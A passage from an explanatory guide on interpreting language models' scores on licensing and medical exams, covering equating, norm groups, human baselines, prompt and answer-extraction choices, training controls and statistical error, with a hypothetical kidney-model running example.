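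Passing marks also depend partly on policy. Many US states license lawyers with the Uniform Bar Exam, which is scored out of 400. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that the states' passing marks range from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. A model that scored 265 would pass in Minnesota but fail in Arizona.

### Equating and scaled scores

Suppose examinees averaged 74% on last year's kidney exam and 70% on this year's. Either this year's examinees were weaker or the exam was harder. An exam board can find out which by putting some of the same questions in both exams. If the two groups did equally well on the shared questions, they were probably equally able, and this year's exam was about 4 points harder. The board would then report the same score for 70% this year as for 74% last year. This adjustment is called equating, and the reported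 number is a scaled score, which is a position on a fixed scale, not a percentage of correct answers.

On the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, the scaled score differs from the percentage of questions answered correctly. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the 200 questions correctly, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, repeated the test and got 75.6%. To find the scaled score, he multiplied the number of correct answers by 190/200, which gives about 144, and looked this up in a chart based on official data. The result was 158 out of 200. Reading that as 79% correct would overstate GPT-4's accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

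Tests of language models often ignore equating. In *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies that used exams from 2017 to 2024. They applied a passing mark of 60% to all eight types of exam because it was the most common one. In one of the studies, GPT-3.5 scored 59% on the 2017 nursing exam and 46% on the 2020 exam. Each exam had over 230 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be chance, and the 2020 exam was probably harder for GPT-3.5. If a developer compared a small model's score on the 2017 exam with a large model's score on the 2020 exam, the difference between the exams alone could give the small model a 13-point lead.

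Equating exam papers using human results may not make a model's scores comparable across them. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* used three papers from the German medical licensing exam. Students averaged 76%, with no significant difference between the papers. GPT-4 scored 85% over all three but 91% on the April 2022 paper. Adjusting for the students' results would have barely changed GPT-4's scores, although one paper apparently suited it better than the others. So both models in a comparison should take the same paper, even if the board's scaled scores are available.

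### Norm groups and the 90th percentile

A percentile is the percentage of people in a comparison group, called the norm group, who scored lower than the examinee. For a kidney exam, the norm group could be medical students, trainees sitting the exam for the first time, people retaking it after failing, or specialists renewing their certificates.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose first-time takers of the kidney exam average 76%, repeaters average 68%, and repeaters make up a fifth of all examinees. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the two models' percentiles are:

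| Norm group | Trained model (78%) | Large model (73%) |
|---|---|---|
| First-time takers | 63rd | 31st |
| All examinees | 69th | 41st |
| Repeaters | 95th | 80th |

The trained model leads by ten questions in every row. A developer could quote the 95th percentile to make the model's performance look strong, or the 63rd against the 31st to make its lead look large.

OpenAI made this problem widely known when it announced GPT-4 and reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam. Martínez found no source for the figure in OpenAI's technical report. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so people rely on unofficial estimates, mostly from charts that Illinois used to release for its own, similar exam. Katz and colleagues noted in a footnote to an early draft of their paper that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on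 a recent chart.

The Illinois chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 298 (297 in the final version of the paper). But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-time takers. The median score on the state's February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July.

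Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups:

| Norm group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. For first-time takers, Martínez used their national average on the multiple-choice half, 143.8, and doubled it to get 287.6 for the whole exam, because the essays are scaled to match. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its standard deviation (σ) from New York's passing mark (x) and pass rate:

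σ = (x − 287.6) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the passing mark, calculated from the share of people who failed. On the resulting curve, GPT-4 scored higher than 62% of first-time takers.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common passing mark. About 31% of first-time takers fall below 270, which leaves 69%. GPT-4 outscored 62% of all first-time takers, so it outscored (62 − 31)/69, or about 45%, of those who passed. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but the 45th fits its detailed results.

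The assumptions could easily shift these estimates by a few percentile points, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-4 to reach the 90th percentile. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported that Katz and Bommarito stood by their figure and considered it conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with examinees from before the pandemic. Neither reason addresses the repeaters in the February group, and Martínez's July chart also predates the pandemic. The final version of Katz and Bommarito's paper focuses on the passing marks, which GPT-4 cleared in every state that uses the exam. Martínez's criticism weakens that claim much less, because it doesn't depend on a norm group.

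The essay scores are less certain than the multiple-choice score. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with good answers that state bars had published. Official graders have a detailed scoring guide and practise on 30 essays to make their grades consistent. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce this process. They asked other lawyers to check samples, who gave grades at least as high as the authors' own.

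Percentiles can also exaggerate small changes in accuracy. Martínez tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions with a bare instruction and then with detailed instructions and worked examples. Its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, but its percentile among those who passed rose from the 48th to the 82nd, because many people's scores cluster in the middle of the range.

The right norm group depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as recommending a comparison with first-time takers in general, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. Even those who passed were mostly recent law graduates when they took the exam. A developer who wants to compare a kidney model with practising kidney specialists needs scores from specialists with years of practice.

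### Where "human expert" scores come from

Papers about medical models often quote three expert scores: 87% on MedQA, 90% on MedMCQA and 78% on PubMedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal still used all three in November 2026. *AgentClinic* (2024), a test of models in simulated consultations, cites Liévin and colleagues for the MedQA figure. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (2022), Liévin, Hother and colleagues list all three as the "expert score", along with passing scores of 60% for MedQA and 50% for MedMCQA. They don't state in their main results who the experts were, how many took part or how much time they had.

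The word "expert" is doubtful, given what is known about the question sets. MedQA combines questions from all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, which doctors normally take over several years. Nobody sits MedQA as a single exam, so neither 87% nor 60% can be an official result for it. People normally take the Indian entrance exams behind MedMCQA to compete for places to train as specialists.

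The origin of the PubMedQA figure is clearer. The dataset's creators reported 78% as one person's score. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which presents Google's model Med-PaLM 2, attributes most of the strongest models' remaining errors on PubMedQA to unreliable labels in the answer key, and cites the low human score as support. If so, a model that scores 82% may just agree with an unreliable key more often than one person did.

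When Nananukul and Kejriwal judged whether the best model had beaten the experts, they gave its score a margin of error but treated the expert scores as exact. But one person's 78% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points from the choice of questions alone, and another person might score higher or lower.

Zuo and colleagues are more open about who their experts were. They label them "Expert (Pre-Licensed)", meaning senior medical students and trainees who had not yet qualified and were preparing for licensing exams. This group averaged 42.6% on the text questions, based on answers that the original question providers had collected. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly higher, at 44.7%.

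The people and the models did not see quite the same questions, because the people answered before every text question was given ten options. Zuo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for people because the medical content stayed the same, but extra options make guessing less successful. If the original questions had five options and people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 42.6% would fall to about 35% with ten.

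The German study has a better baseline because its human results come from students who took the same papers as a real exam. A kidney model's developer should look for a comparison like this and report the number of people, their stage of training, the date and the time limit. If no such figures exist, leaving out the human comparison is better than using an expert score of unknown origin.

### Parts of the exam that models skip

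A passing mark applies to the whole exam, but models often take only part of it. Zong and colleagues note that many tests of models leave out questions with images or tables, which may inflate the scores. The German study also left out image questions, but students' scores on the rest were similar to their scores on the full exam, so the remaining questions were about as hard for people.

The effect can be larger on other exams. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, collected 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Visual material accompanied 38% of all questions and 63% of the mathematics questions, so a model that skipped questions with visuals would miss most of the mathematics exam.

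If a developer has to drop questions, the board can recalculate the passing mark from the judges' estimates. Suppose the developer drops the question about the rare inherited disease because it includes a photograph of a kidney biopsy. The estimates for the other three questions add up to 2.3, so the passing mark rises from 70% to 77%. A text-only model that scored 72% on those three questions would fail, even though its score is above the original mark.

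Essays can change the result even more. They make up half of the bar exam, and compared with people who had passed, GPT-4 scored at the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice questions but at the 15th on the essays. Katz and colleagues also lightly reworded the essay questions and gave them to GPT-4 one part at a time, whereas a human examinee has to deal with all the parts together. Some US states also require other tests, including one on professional responsibility.

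In medicine, candidates may also face practical stations, where an assessor watches them examine a patient or an actor. A language model can't take the physical part of such a test. If a model has taken only the written paper and passed, its developer can claim that pass, but not a pass in the licensing exam.

### Questions that are hard for people and easy for models

Even if a model takes the whole exam, its total may not mean what the same total means for a person. Many boards analyse results with item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of examinees together. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as:

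P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the examinee's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the examinee has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. Each question has the same difficulty for everyone, so the order from easy to hard should be the same for every examinee. If this holds, knowing which questions the examinee got right adds no information about ability beyond the total score.

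In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models and people find the same questions difficult. They gave 21 models four sets of exam questions, used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models, and compared these estimates with difficulty ratings based on people's results. For the medical questions, the ratings came from over 300 students per question.

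| Exam | Rank correlation between human and model difficulty | Questions that at least 90% of models got right | The same share among the hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing (667 questions) | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, nearly all the models solved 70.4% of the questions that students found hardest, almost as large a share as on the whole exam. How hard students found a question therefore did little to predict whether models would struggle with it. It was a better predictor on the SAT, the American college admission test.

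Questions that were easy for people but hard for models were rare. Of the questions that people found easiest, the share that more than half the models missed ranged from zero in medicine to 1.3% in SAT mathematics. These results don't support the common idea that models often solve hard exam questions but fail easy ones, at least for written multiple-choice exams like these.

The low medical correlation may be partly a ceiling effect. If almost every model answers most of the questions correctly, their results provide little information for ranking the questions by difficulty. Even Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023, got 71% right. Some models may also have seen the questions in training. Under either explanation, a correct answer to a hard question is weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person, so the total score is no easier to interpret.

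GPT-4's bar exam results were similarly uneven across subjects. Katz and colleagues compared them with students' average scores on the examiners' practice platform. GPT-4 scored 88% in contract law, where students averaged 70%, but only 65% in torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), where students averaged 71%. A student with GPT-4's overall score would usually be above average in both.

The developer of the kidney model can check for this by asking the board how many examinees got each question right. Suppose people who score 78% overall get 95% of the easiest third of the questions right, 80% of the middle third and 59% of the hardest. If the trained model scores 80%, 78% and 76%, its total is the same, but it is weaker than those people on the easy questions and much stronger on the hard ones. Its 78% would then be a poor guide to how it compares with a person who got the same score.

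So far, language models are poor judges of how hard questions are for people, which makes them a weak substitute for people in setting a passing mark or creating a norm group. Brant and colleagues asked ten models to rate the difficulty of the ENEM questions and compared the ratings with official figures based on students' results. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but the models consistently underestimated how hard they were. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, 2026) found the same tendency in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which did worse than the older GPT-4.1 at sorting reading and writing questions by difficulty. A panel of such models would probably overestimate what a borderline candidate can do and set the passing mark too high.

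Zhou and colleagues note that models used as simulated examinees answer too accurately and too uniformly to represent a human population. To improve on this, they used a 15-question fraction-subtraction test that 536 schoolchildren had taken. They told each simulated pupil which of five skills it had mastered, such as borrowing from a whole number.

For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the best case, the rank correlation between simulated and human difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched the real pupils'. This is a large improvement, but fraction subtraction, unlike kidney medicine, divides neatly into a few skills. Reaching 0.90 also required data from real pupils, which a developer without a norm group lacks.

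### Comparing two models without a norm group

Passing marks and percentiles arguably don't matter for the main claim in these reports, which is that one model beats another. If two models answer the same 200 questions and one gets 156 right and the other 146, no passing mark, scaled score or norm group can reverse that order. In the kidney table, the trained model was ahead in every row, although the percentiles varied widely.

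This argument is correct about which model scored higher on that exam. It fails if the developer takes the large model's score from a different year's exam, or from a version that includes image questions the small model skipped. The scores then need to be adjusted for difficulty, and the human data that boards use for equating may not suit models.

The size of the lead is harder to interpret than its direction, because boards choose questions that separate stronger from weaker people, and many of these may not separate models. Suppose both models get the same 130 of the 200 questions right. On the other 70, the trained model gets 26 right and the large model 16. The lead is then 5 percentage points on the whole exam but about 14 on those 70 questions. The 5-point figure therefore depends partly on how many of the board's questions are easy for both models.

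A win over another model also doesn't show how either model compares with a specialist. If the average kidney specialist scores 85% on this exam, the trained model is still 7 points behind, even though it beat a larger model. A developer who claims only that the small model outscored the large one can leave human scores out of the report. To claim that the model performs at a specialist's level, the developer needs scores from specialists who answered the same questions, and has to check that their total score means roughly the same thing as the model's.

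## Setting up a fair comparison between the two models

Besides giving both models the same questions, the evaluator has to decide how to word the prompt, how long each model may reason, how many attempts it gets and how a program reads its answers. Any of these choices can create or hide a lead. The developer of a small model usually knows how to get the best out of it and has spent much less time on the larger one, so careless choices are more likely to favour the small model.

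### Conditions to match or report

| Condition | What to match or report |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text, any worked examples, and how many versions the developer tried for each model |
| Reasoning | The reasoning mode, the token limit and the number of tokens each model used |
| Attempts | The number of runs, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best run |
| Tools and search | Web access, calculators, and any library of documents inside a product |
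| Answer extraction | The rules that turn a reply into an option letter, and how often they failed for each model |
| Language | The language of the prompt and questions, and the languages each model handles well |
| Version | The full model name, the date of the test, and any compression to fit smaller hardware |

Identical settings aren't always fair to every model. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 openly available models on medical questions, giving them all the same five worked examples in the same order. But it put this text into each model's own chat format, because an unfamiliar format would have penalised some models for reasons unrelated to medicine.

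Repeated runs matter even when a model's randomness setting is zero. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (Marques, 2026) tested ten systems five times each on an exam with 99 scored questions, shuffling the questions and options each time. GPT-5's score ranged from 91.9% to 96.0%. Comparing the small model's best run with a single run of the large one could therefore favor the small model by several points.

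### A prompt tuned for one model

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, measured how much a developer can gain by tuning the prompt for only one of the two models being compared. They compared seven medical language models with the general-purpose models they were built from. For each model and question set, they tried 11 prompt formats with each of ten sets of three worked examples, then used separate validation questions to pick the best of the 110 combinations.

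They also ran the test without worked examples, so they tuned only the prompt's format. The medical model won 9.4% of these comparisons when they tuned the prompt for both models and ignored differences that chance could explain, but 70.5% when they tuned it only for the medical model and counted every difference.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, reports that tuning only Clinical-Camel-70B's prompt raised its win rate from 0% to 54.5% and cut its loss rate from 36.4% to zero. Yet the best prompt formats for Clinical-Camel and its base model, Llama 2 70B, looked almost the same. On one question set, Clinical-Camel's best format put the word "Question" between pairs of asterisks, with an equals sign after it, while Llama 2's had hash marks before the word and a colon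 after it.

Bi and colleagues found much less sensitivity. Across 20 of their models, scores with the five worked examples correlated at 0.991 with scores without any. But those models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and even with a correlation that high, two closely matched models can swap ranks.

To check whether the prompt explains the small model's lead, a developer can report two results. In one, both models get the same neutral prompt. In the other, each model gets its own best prompt, chosen on questions outside the exam and with the same number of tries for each model. If the small model leads in both, the prompt is unlikely to be the reason.

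### Turning a reply into an answer

When Abdin and colleagues compared Phi-4 with larger models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.3% on the MATH benchmark, while Meta reports 77%. The gap was similar on the programming benchmark HumanEval, at 78.9% against Meta's 88%. Abdin and colleagues used OpenAI's public testing software, which requires a strict answer format, and they suggest that Llama models have particular trouble following that format.

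Phi-4 scored 80.4% on MATH, so it led Llama by 14 points under the strict format but by only 3 if Meta's figure is right. Other differences between the two setups may have contributed to the gap between Llama's scores. Llama can generally follow instructions, since it scored 89.3% on IFEval, a test of that skill, compared with 63.0% for Phi-4. Abdin and colleagues had a reasonable motive for their choice of setup, because anyone can repeat the test, and they gave Meta's figures in a footnote. But readers who looked only at the table of scores would overestimate Phi-4's lead.

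Scoring multiple-choice answers can also make a comparison unfair. Bi and colleagues' program first looks for a phrase such as "the answer is B". If it finds none, it takes the first option letter in the reply, and if there is no letter, it marks the reply wrong. The same rules apply to every model, but they suit some answer styles better than others. A reply that starts by explaining why A is unlikely and ends by preferring C could count as A. About 99% of replies from the group that includes Phi4-Reasoning, a later version of Phi-4, came in the required form, compared with 95% for Llama 3 models, so the fallback rules affected Llama's scores more.

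Jeong and colleagues marked a reply wrong if it matched more than one option. They then repeated the tests, allowing the models to output only an option letter. In the extended version, this change alone took the medical model Meditron-70B from beating its base model on none of the medical question sets to beating it on 30.8% of them. Some other medical models did worse.

Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, trained a separate model to identify which option each reply meant. They labelled 600 replies by hand, using 400 to train the model and 200 to test it. It was right 96.5% of the time. At that rate it would misread about seven answers on a 200-question exam, which is a lot when one model leads by ten questions. Having a person check every unclear reply by hand, without knowing which model wrote it, is safer.

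### Reasoning and language in OpenMedEval

A small model can also score higher because it reasons at greater length. Bi and colleagues report that Phi4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on long worked answers, averaged 73.1% over 93 sets of medical questions and outscored Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model almost 30 times its size. The top ten models all had reasoning training, and Bi and colleagues estimate the advantage of such training at 20 to 40 points.

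| Model | US licensing questions | Chinese medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| Phi4-Reasoning (14 billion) | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 95.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 88.5% | 55.1% |
| QwQ (32 billion) | 82.1% | 78.1% |

The overall average mostly reflects performance on the Chinese exams, since 99.9% of the questions are in Chinese. Phi4-Reasoning and Llama were level on the US questions, but neither had much room to improve, so this doesn't show that reasoning training is useless in English. Part of Phi4-Reasoning's 20-point lead over Llama on the Chinese exams could come from how well each model reads Chinese. Language can't explain the whole lead, though, because Qwen3, which Alibaba built for both Chinese and English, also trailed Phi4-Reasoning by 17 points.

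The prompt may have widened the gap. Bi and colleagues asked every model to reason and then give a letter, but they describe their worked examples as giving the letter first, followed by a short explanation. A general-purpose model that copied the examples would have given its answer before reasoning. A model with reasoning training was probably more likely to reason first anyway.

The token limit had the opposite effect. Every reply was limited to 2,048 tokens, and a reply that reached the limit before giving an answer counted as wrong. This penalises models that reason at length, even though the limit was the same for both models. Bi and colleagues did not record how many replies were cut off.

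Some of the US scores also don't seem to match a whole number of correct answers. The two English sets contain 453 questions in total. The scores on one of them, a set of kidney questions, fit a total of 79, which would leave 374 US licensing questions. Five of the ten leading models have scores that fit that number, such as QwQ's 82.09% (307 correct). The other five, including Phi4-Reasoning's 95.50%, don't fit, and neither does Llama's 95.0%. Someone may have rounded these figures, or the models may have answered different numbers of questions, although Bi and colleagues state that every model answered all of them. Readers can run this check on any published percentage if they know the length of the exam.

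Comparing Phi4-Reasoning with Phi-4 on the same exams would isolate the effect of reasoning training much better than comparing it with Llama. When a developer claims that a small specialist model outscores a large one, the large model should have its reasoning mode on if the small one does. If the large model has no such mode, the prompt should at least ask it to reason before answering. The developer should also report the cost per question, because a small model can use several times as many tokens as a large one and still be cheaper to run.

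### Finding the source of the gain

Even under matched conditions, the kidney model's 5-point lead could come from its subject knowledge, from practice with exam questions or from a good base model. The developer can separate these by testing some additional models on the same exam. In the running example, suppose the results are:

| Model | Kidney exam |
|---|---|
| Base model | 62% |
| Base model trained on heart questions | 69% |
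| Base model trained on kidney questions | 78% |
| Large model | 73% |
| Large model with worked kidney examples in the prompt | 76% |
| Large model trained on the kidney questions | 85% |
| Teacher | 83% |

Training on heart questions added 7 points, which agrees with the earlier estimate that about 7 of the kidney model's 16 points came from general skill at medical exams. For a fair test, the heart questions must come from the same teacher as the kidney questions and match them in format and number.

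Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cuts the small model's lead from 5 points to 2. Giving the large model the same training as the small one puts it 7 points ahead. The developer's data is evidently good, but the original test compared a model trained on this data with one that wasn't. The original result is still useful to a hospital that can run only a small model, but it doesn't show that size no longer matters for kidney questions.

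Outsiders can't always train a large commercial model. When they can't, they can train a large open model instead, or put worked examples in the commercial model's prompt. Worked examples are a weaker substitute for training because a prompt holds far fewer of them than a training set does.

The kidney model scores 5 points below its teacher on this exam, so a hospital that could use the teacher directly would have the higher-scoring model. But a student can outscore its teacher, as Phi-4 did with GPT-4o on the mathematics contests. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4 also scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 56.1% to GPT-4o's 50.6%.

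### Medical models against their base models

The most basic control is to compare a medical model with its base model, and many developers have skipped this comparison or done it badly. Jeong and colleagues ran it for seven medical models on 13 sets of medical questions. When each model had its own tuned prompt with three worked examples, the medical model did better than its base model in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

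The results varied widely by model. BioMistral-7B won 46.2% of its comparisons and lost none, though its absolute scores were low. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost 92.3%. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had already learned much of the material. Most of the medical models had trained on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and general training data often includes PubMed too.

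In the extended version, Jeong and colleagues also trained both models in each pair on the question sets before testing them. The medical models then did better, by an average of 1.6 points. They won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none. On questions about real clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties.

These results are mostly of historical interest, since the base models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and an early Mistral. In 2026, Bi and colleagues repeated the conclusion that specialised medical models have not consistently done better, but they cited models of the same generation. The results also provide little evidence about synthetic questions. Most of the medical models had continued their training on articles, and Jeong and colleagues had to exclude the three Med42 models from the exam-style tests because those models had already trained on the question sets.

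### Meerkat: reasoning skill or exam practice

Training on questions and worked answers has produced larger gains. *Small language models learn enhanced reasoning skills from medical textbooks* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents Meerkat, one of the small medical models from the invented-organ experiment. Its developers extracted chains of reasoning from 18 medical textbooks and combined them with other medical instruction data, totalling 441,000 training examples. This mixture is broader than the one Griot and colleagues describe, which consists only of multiple-choice questions.

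Across six sets of exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter Meerkat outscored its counterparts by 22.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter version outscored its own counterparts by 10.6%. A sceptic could argue that textbook questions with worked answers mainly teach a model how to take exams. Meerkat's gain on the English questions about the invented organ supports this to some extent.

Kim and colleagues argue that the training improved reasoning. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, training raised one model's score from 7 to 16 and the other's from 13 to 20. The human score was 13.7. Experts also rated Meerkat's written reasoning higher for completeness, factual accuracy, clarity and logical consistency.

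The ratings are some evidence of better reasoning, since skill at eliminating options wouldn't make an explanation more accurate. But a model can learn to write clear, well-organised explanations by imitating worked answers, so the ratings for clarity are weaker evidence than those for accuracy. Familiarity with ordinary exam questions also doesn't easily explain the gain on the journal cases. Kim and colleagues probably have the better argument that reasoning improved somewhat, but the sceptic may still be right about the size of the exam gains. Training the same base models on worked answers from an unrelated subject would help settle this.

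### Training on the wrong specialty

Yan and colleagues tried something similar in medicine. They used GPT-3.5 to sort questions from MedQA and MedMCQA by specialty, with a medical expert checking the results. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on one specialty, and tested each copy on six specialties.

| Test questions | Before training | After training on the same specialty | Best result from another specialty |
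|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 64.0% | 69.3% | 69.9% (neurology) |
| Gastroenterology | 67.5% | 73.3% | 76.5% (cardiology) |
| Infectious diseases | 65.3% | 69.5% | 73.5% (cardiology) |
| Neurology | 66.8% | 76.9% | 76.2% (cardiology) |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 65.0% | 68.7% | 70.5% (cardiology) |
| Paediatrics | 64.5% | 70.2% | 71.7% (neurology) |

Yan and colleagues state that the matching specialty never gave the best result, but their figures show that it did for neurology. Comparing the matching specialty with the best of five alternatives is also a little unfair, because the alternatives have five chances to score high by luck. Averages avoid this problem. Models trained on the matching specialty averaged 71.3% and models trained on one of the others averaged 71.6%, up from 65.5% before training. Training therefore added about 6 points on average, whether or not the specialty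 matched.

The cardiology and neurology sets were also the largest, with about 3,000 questions each, and one of them produced the best result in every row. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 913 questions per specialty, and most of the best results still came from a different specialty. The test sets had only 74 to 102 questions each, so small differences between scores mean little.

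Shared content is an unlikely explanation. On average, 63.4% of specialty terms overlapped between training and test questions from the same specialty, but only 32.8% when the specialties differed. Yan and colleagues think that training mostly shifted the model towards medicine in general, without adding knowledge of a specialty. Training on any one specialty raised the probabilities the model assigned to clinical terms from all six specialties, while training on social science questions did not.

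Practice with the question format is another possible explanation, as it was for part of the astronomy model's gain. Yan and colleagues used the social science model to compare the probabilities of medical terms. That comparison doesn't show whether the model's exam score also rose.

A gain of 6 points from training on the wrong specialty is larger than the kidney model's lead over the large model, so without this control nobody can tell whether subject knowledge decided the result. The control is needed even when a developer has millions of kidney questions, which might well teach a model more about kidneys than the few thousand Yan and colleagues had.

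### A specialised system and a faulty answer key

Marques compared nine general-purpose models with Charcot, a specialised Brazilian Portuguese system, on the 2026 ENAMED, a national exam for assessing medical education. All ten received the same Portuguese prompts and had no web browsing or tools. Charcot scored 97.0%, GPT-5 94.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9%. One statistical analysis did not distinguish Charcot from the six best general models, while another distinguished it from all of them except GPT-5.

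This result isn't evidence about model size, although claims that a specialised model beats the large ones often rest on results like it. Charcot's developer, Voa Health, hasn't disclosed the model's architecture, its training data or whether it looks up documents. Charcot could be a large general model with a library of Brazilian medical guidelines, which would still be available with web browsing turned off. Voa Health also funded the study. Three of the authors own shares in the company, and two of those three are its engineers and helped run the tests. Independent testers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on a lead of 2.6 points.

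The study also tested Phi-4, which had beaten GPT-4o on American mathematics contests. On the Brazilian medical exam, Phi-4 scored 59.4% and GPT-4o 90.9%.

Marques looked for faults in the answer key by flagging questions on which at least three of the ten systems chose the same wrong option in all five runs. Nine questions met this criterion. On one of them, about cultural health knowledge in Indigenous populations, every system chose B, but the preliminary key gave D. The exam authority later changed the key to B.

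Agreement among models doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, because they can make the same mistake. On another flagged question, about a patient who had abandoned tuberculosis treatment, seven systems chose the same wrong option. Charcot chose the keyed answer every time, in line with advice from Brazil's health ministry. The study reports an official correction for only one of the nine flagged questions.

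That correction gives every system one more mark per run, so Charcot's lead over GPT-5 stays the same. Faults matter more on questions where the two models disagree. In the running example, only the trained model answered 26 of the questions correctly, and only the large one answered another 16 correctly. If the key is wrong on three of the 26 and the large model had the right answer each time, then after correction the trained model loses three marks and the large one gains three, which cuts the lead from ten questions to four.

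A kidney specialist should review all 42 questions without knowing which model gave which answer. Reviewing only the questions the small model missed would be unfair, because corrections could only raise its score.

### When the large model is out of date

Papers often call the large model in a comparison "frontier" or "state of the art", but these labels go out of date quickly. Even at the time of the test, the lead can depend heavily on which model is chosen. Charcot led GPT-5 (released in August 2025) by 2.6 points, GPT-4o (May 2024) by 6.1, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model (July 2024), by 23.2. A headline that Charcot had beaten "OpenAI's model" would be true in all three cases, so readers couldn't tell from it how large the lead was.

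Several of the wins and draws described so far involve large models that were already old or have since become so:

| Smaller model | Large model that it beat or matched | Large model released | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstroMLab's model (8 billion) | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2024 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | December 2024 |
| QwQ-Med-3 (32 billion) | o3 | April 2025 | 2025 |
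| Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | November 2026 |
| MedGemma 27B | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | November 2026 |
| Phi4-Reasoning (14 billion) | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | November 2026 |

None of these large models came out in 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released much stronger models since, so none of these results supports a claim that a small model beats the best large models of late 2026. Even a recent paper may use an old model for comparison. The most striking comparison in Bi and colleagues' paper, which appeared in November 2026, is with a model that was more than two years old.

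A new small model may beat an old large one without any specialist training, because small models have improved. Qwen 3.5 9B, a general-purpose model, outscored Llama 4 Maverick on MedQA. If the kidney model's base is a year newer than the large model, some of the 5-point lead may come from that year of progress. Comparing the trained model with its own base model avoids this problem, because the two differ only in the specialist training.

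Someone choosing a model today needs to repeat the test with current large models. Developers can make this easier by publishing their prompts, the models' replies and the scoring program. A fair comparison also needs a new exam, because a newer model may have seen the old one in training.

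## Testing whether the lead is larger than chance

Even when two models take the same exam under matched conditions, the gap between their scores could be due to luck. The kidney model beat the large model by ten questions out of 200. The developer needs to know whether the kidney model would probably win again on another 200 questions of the same kind.

### Question error and run error

Luck affects a score in two ways. The model might have scored higher or lower on a different set of equally difficult questions (question error). It can also answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next (run error).

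Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two with a formula for the variance of a score, the square of its typical random error:

variance = (V + R/K) / n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the model answers each one. V measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and R measures how much its results vary between runs on the same question. Adding questions reduces the error from both V and R, but adding runs reduces only the error from R.

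In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% to 100%. V is then 1/12 and R is 1/6. Answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

The November 2024 mathematics contests used to test Phi-4 had 78 different questions. On Miller's assumptions, a model's percentage of correct answers on 78 questions would have these errors, in percentage points:

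| Runs per question | Run error | Question error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.3 | ±11.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.3 | ±7.0 |
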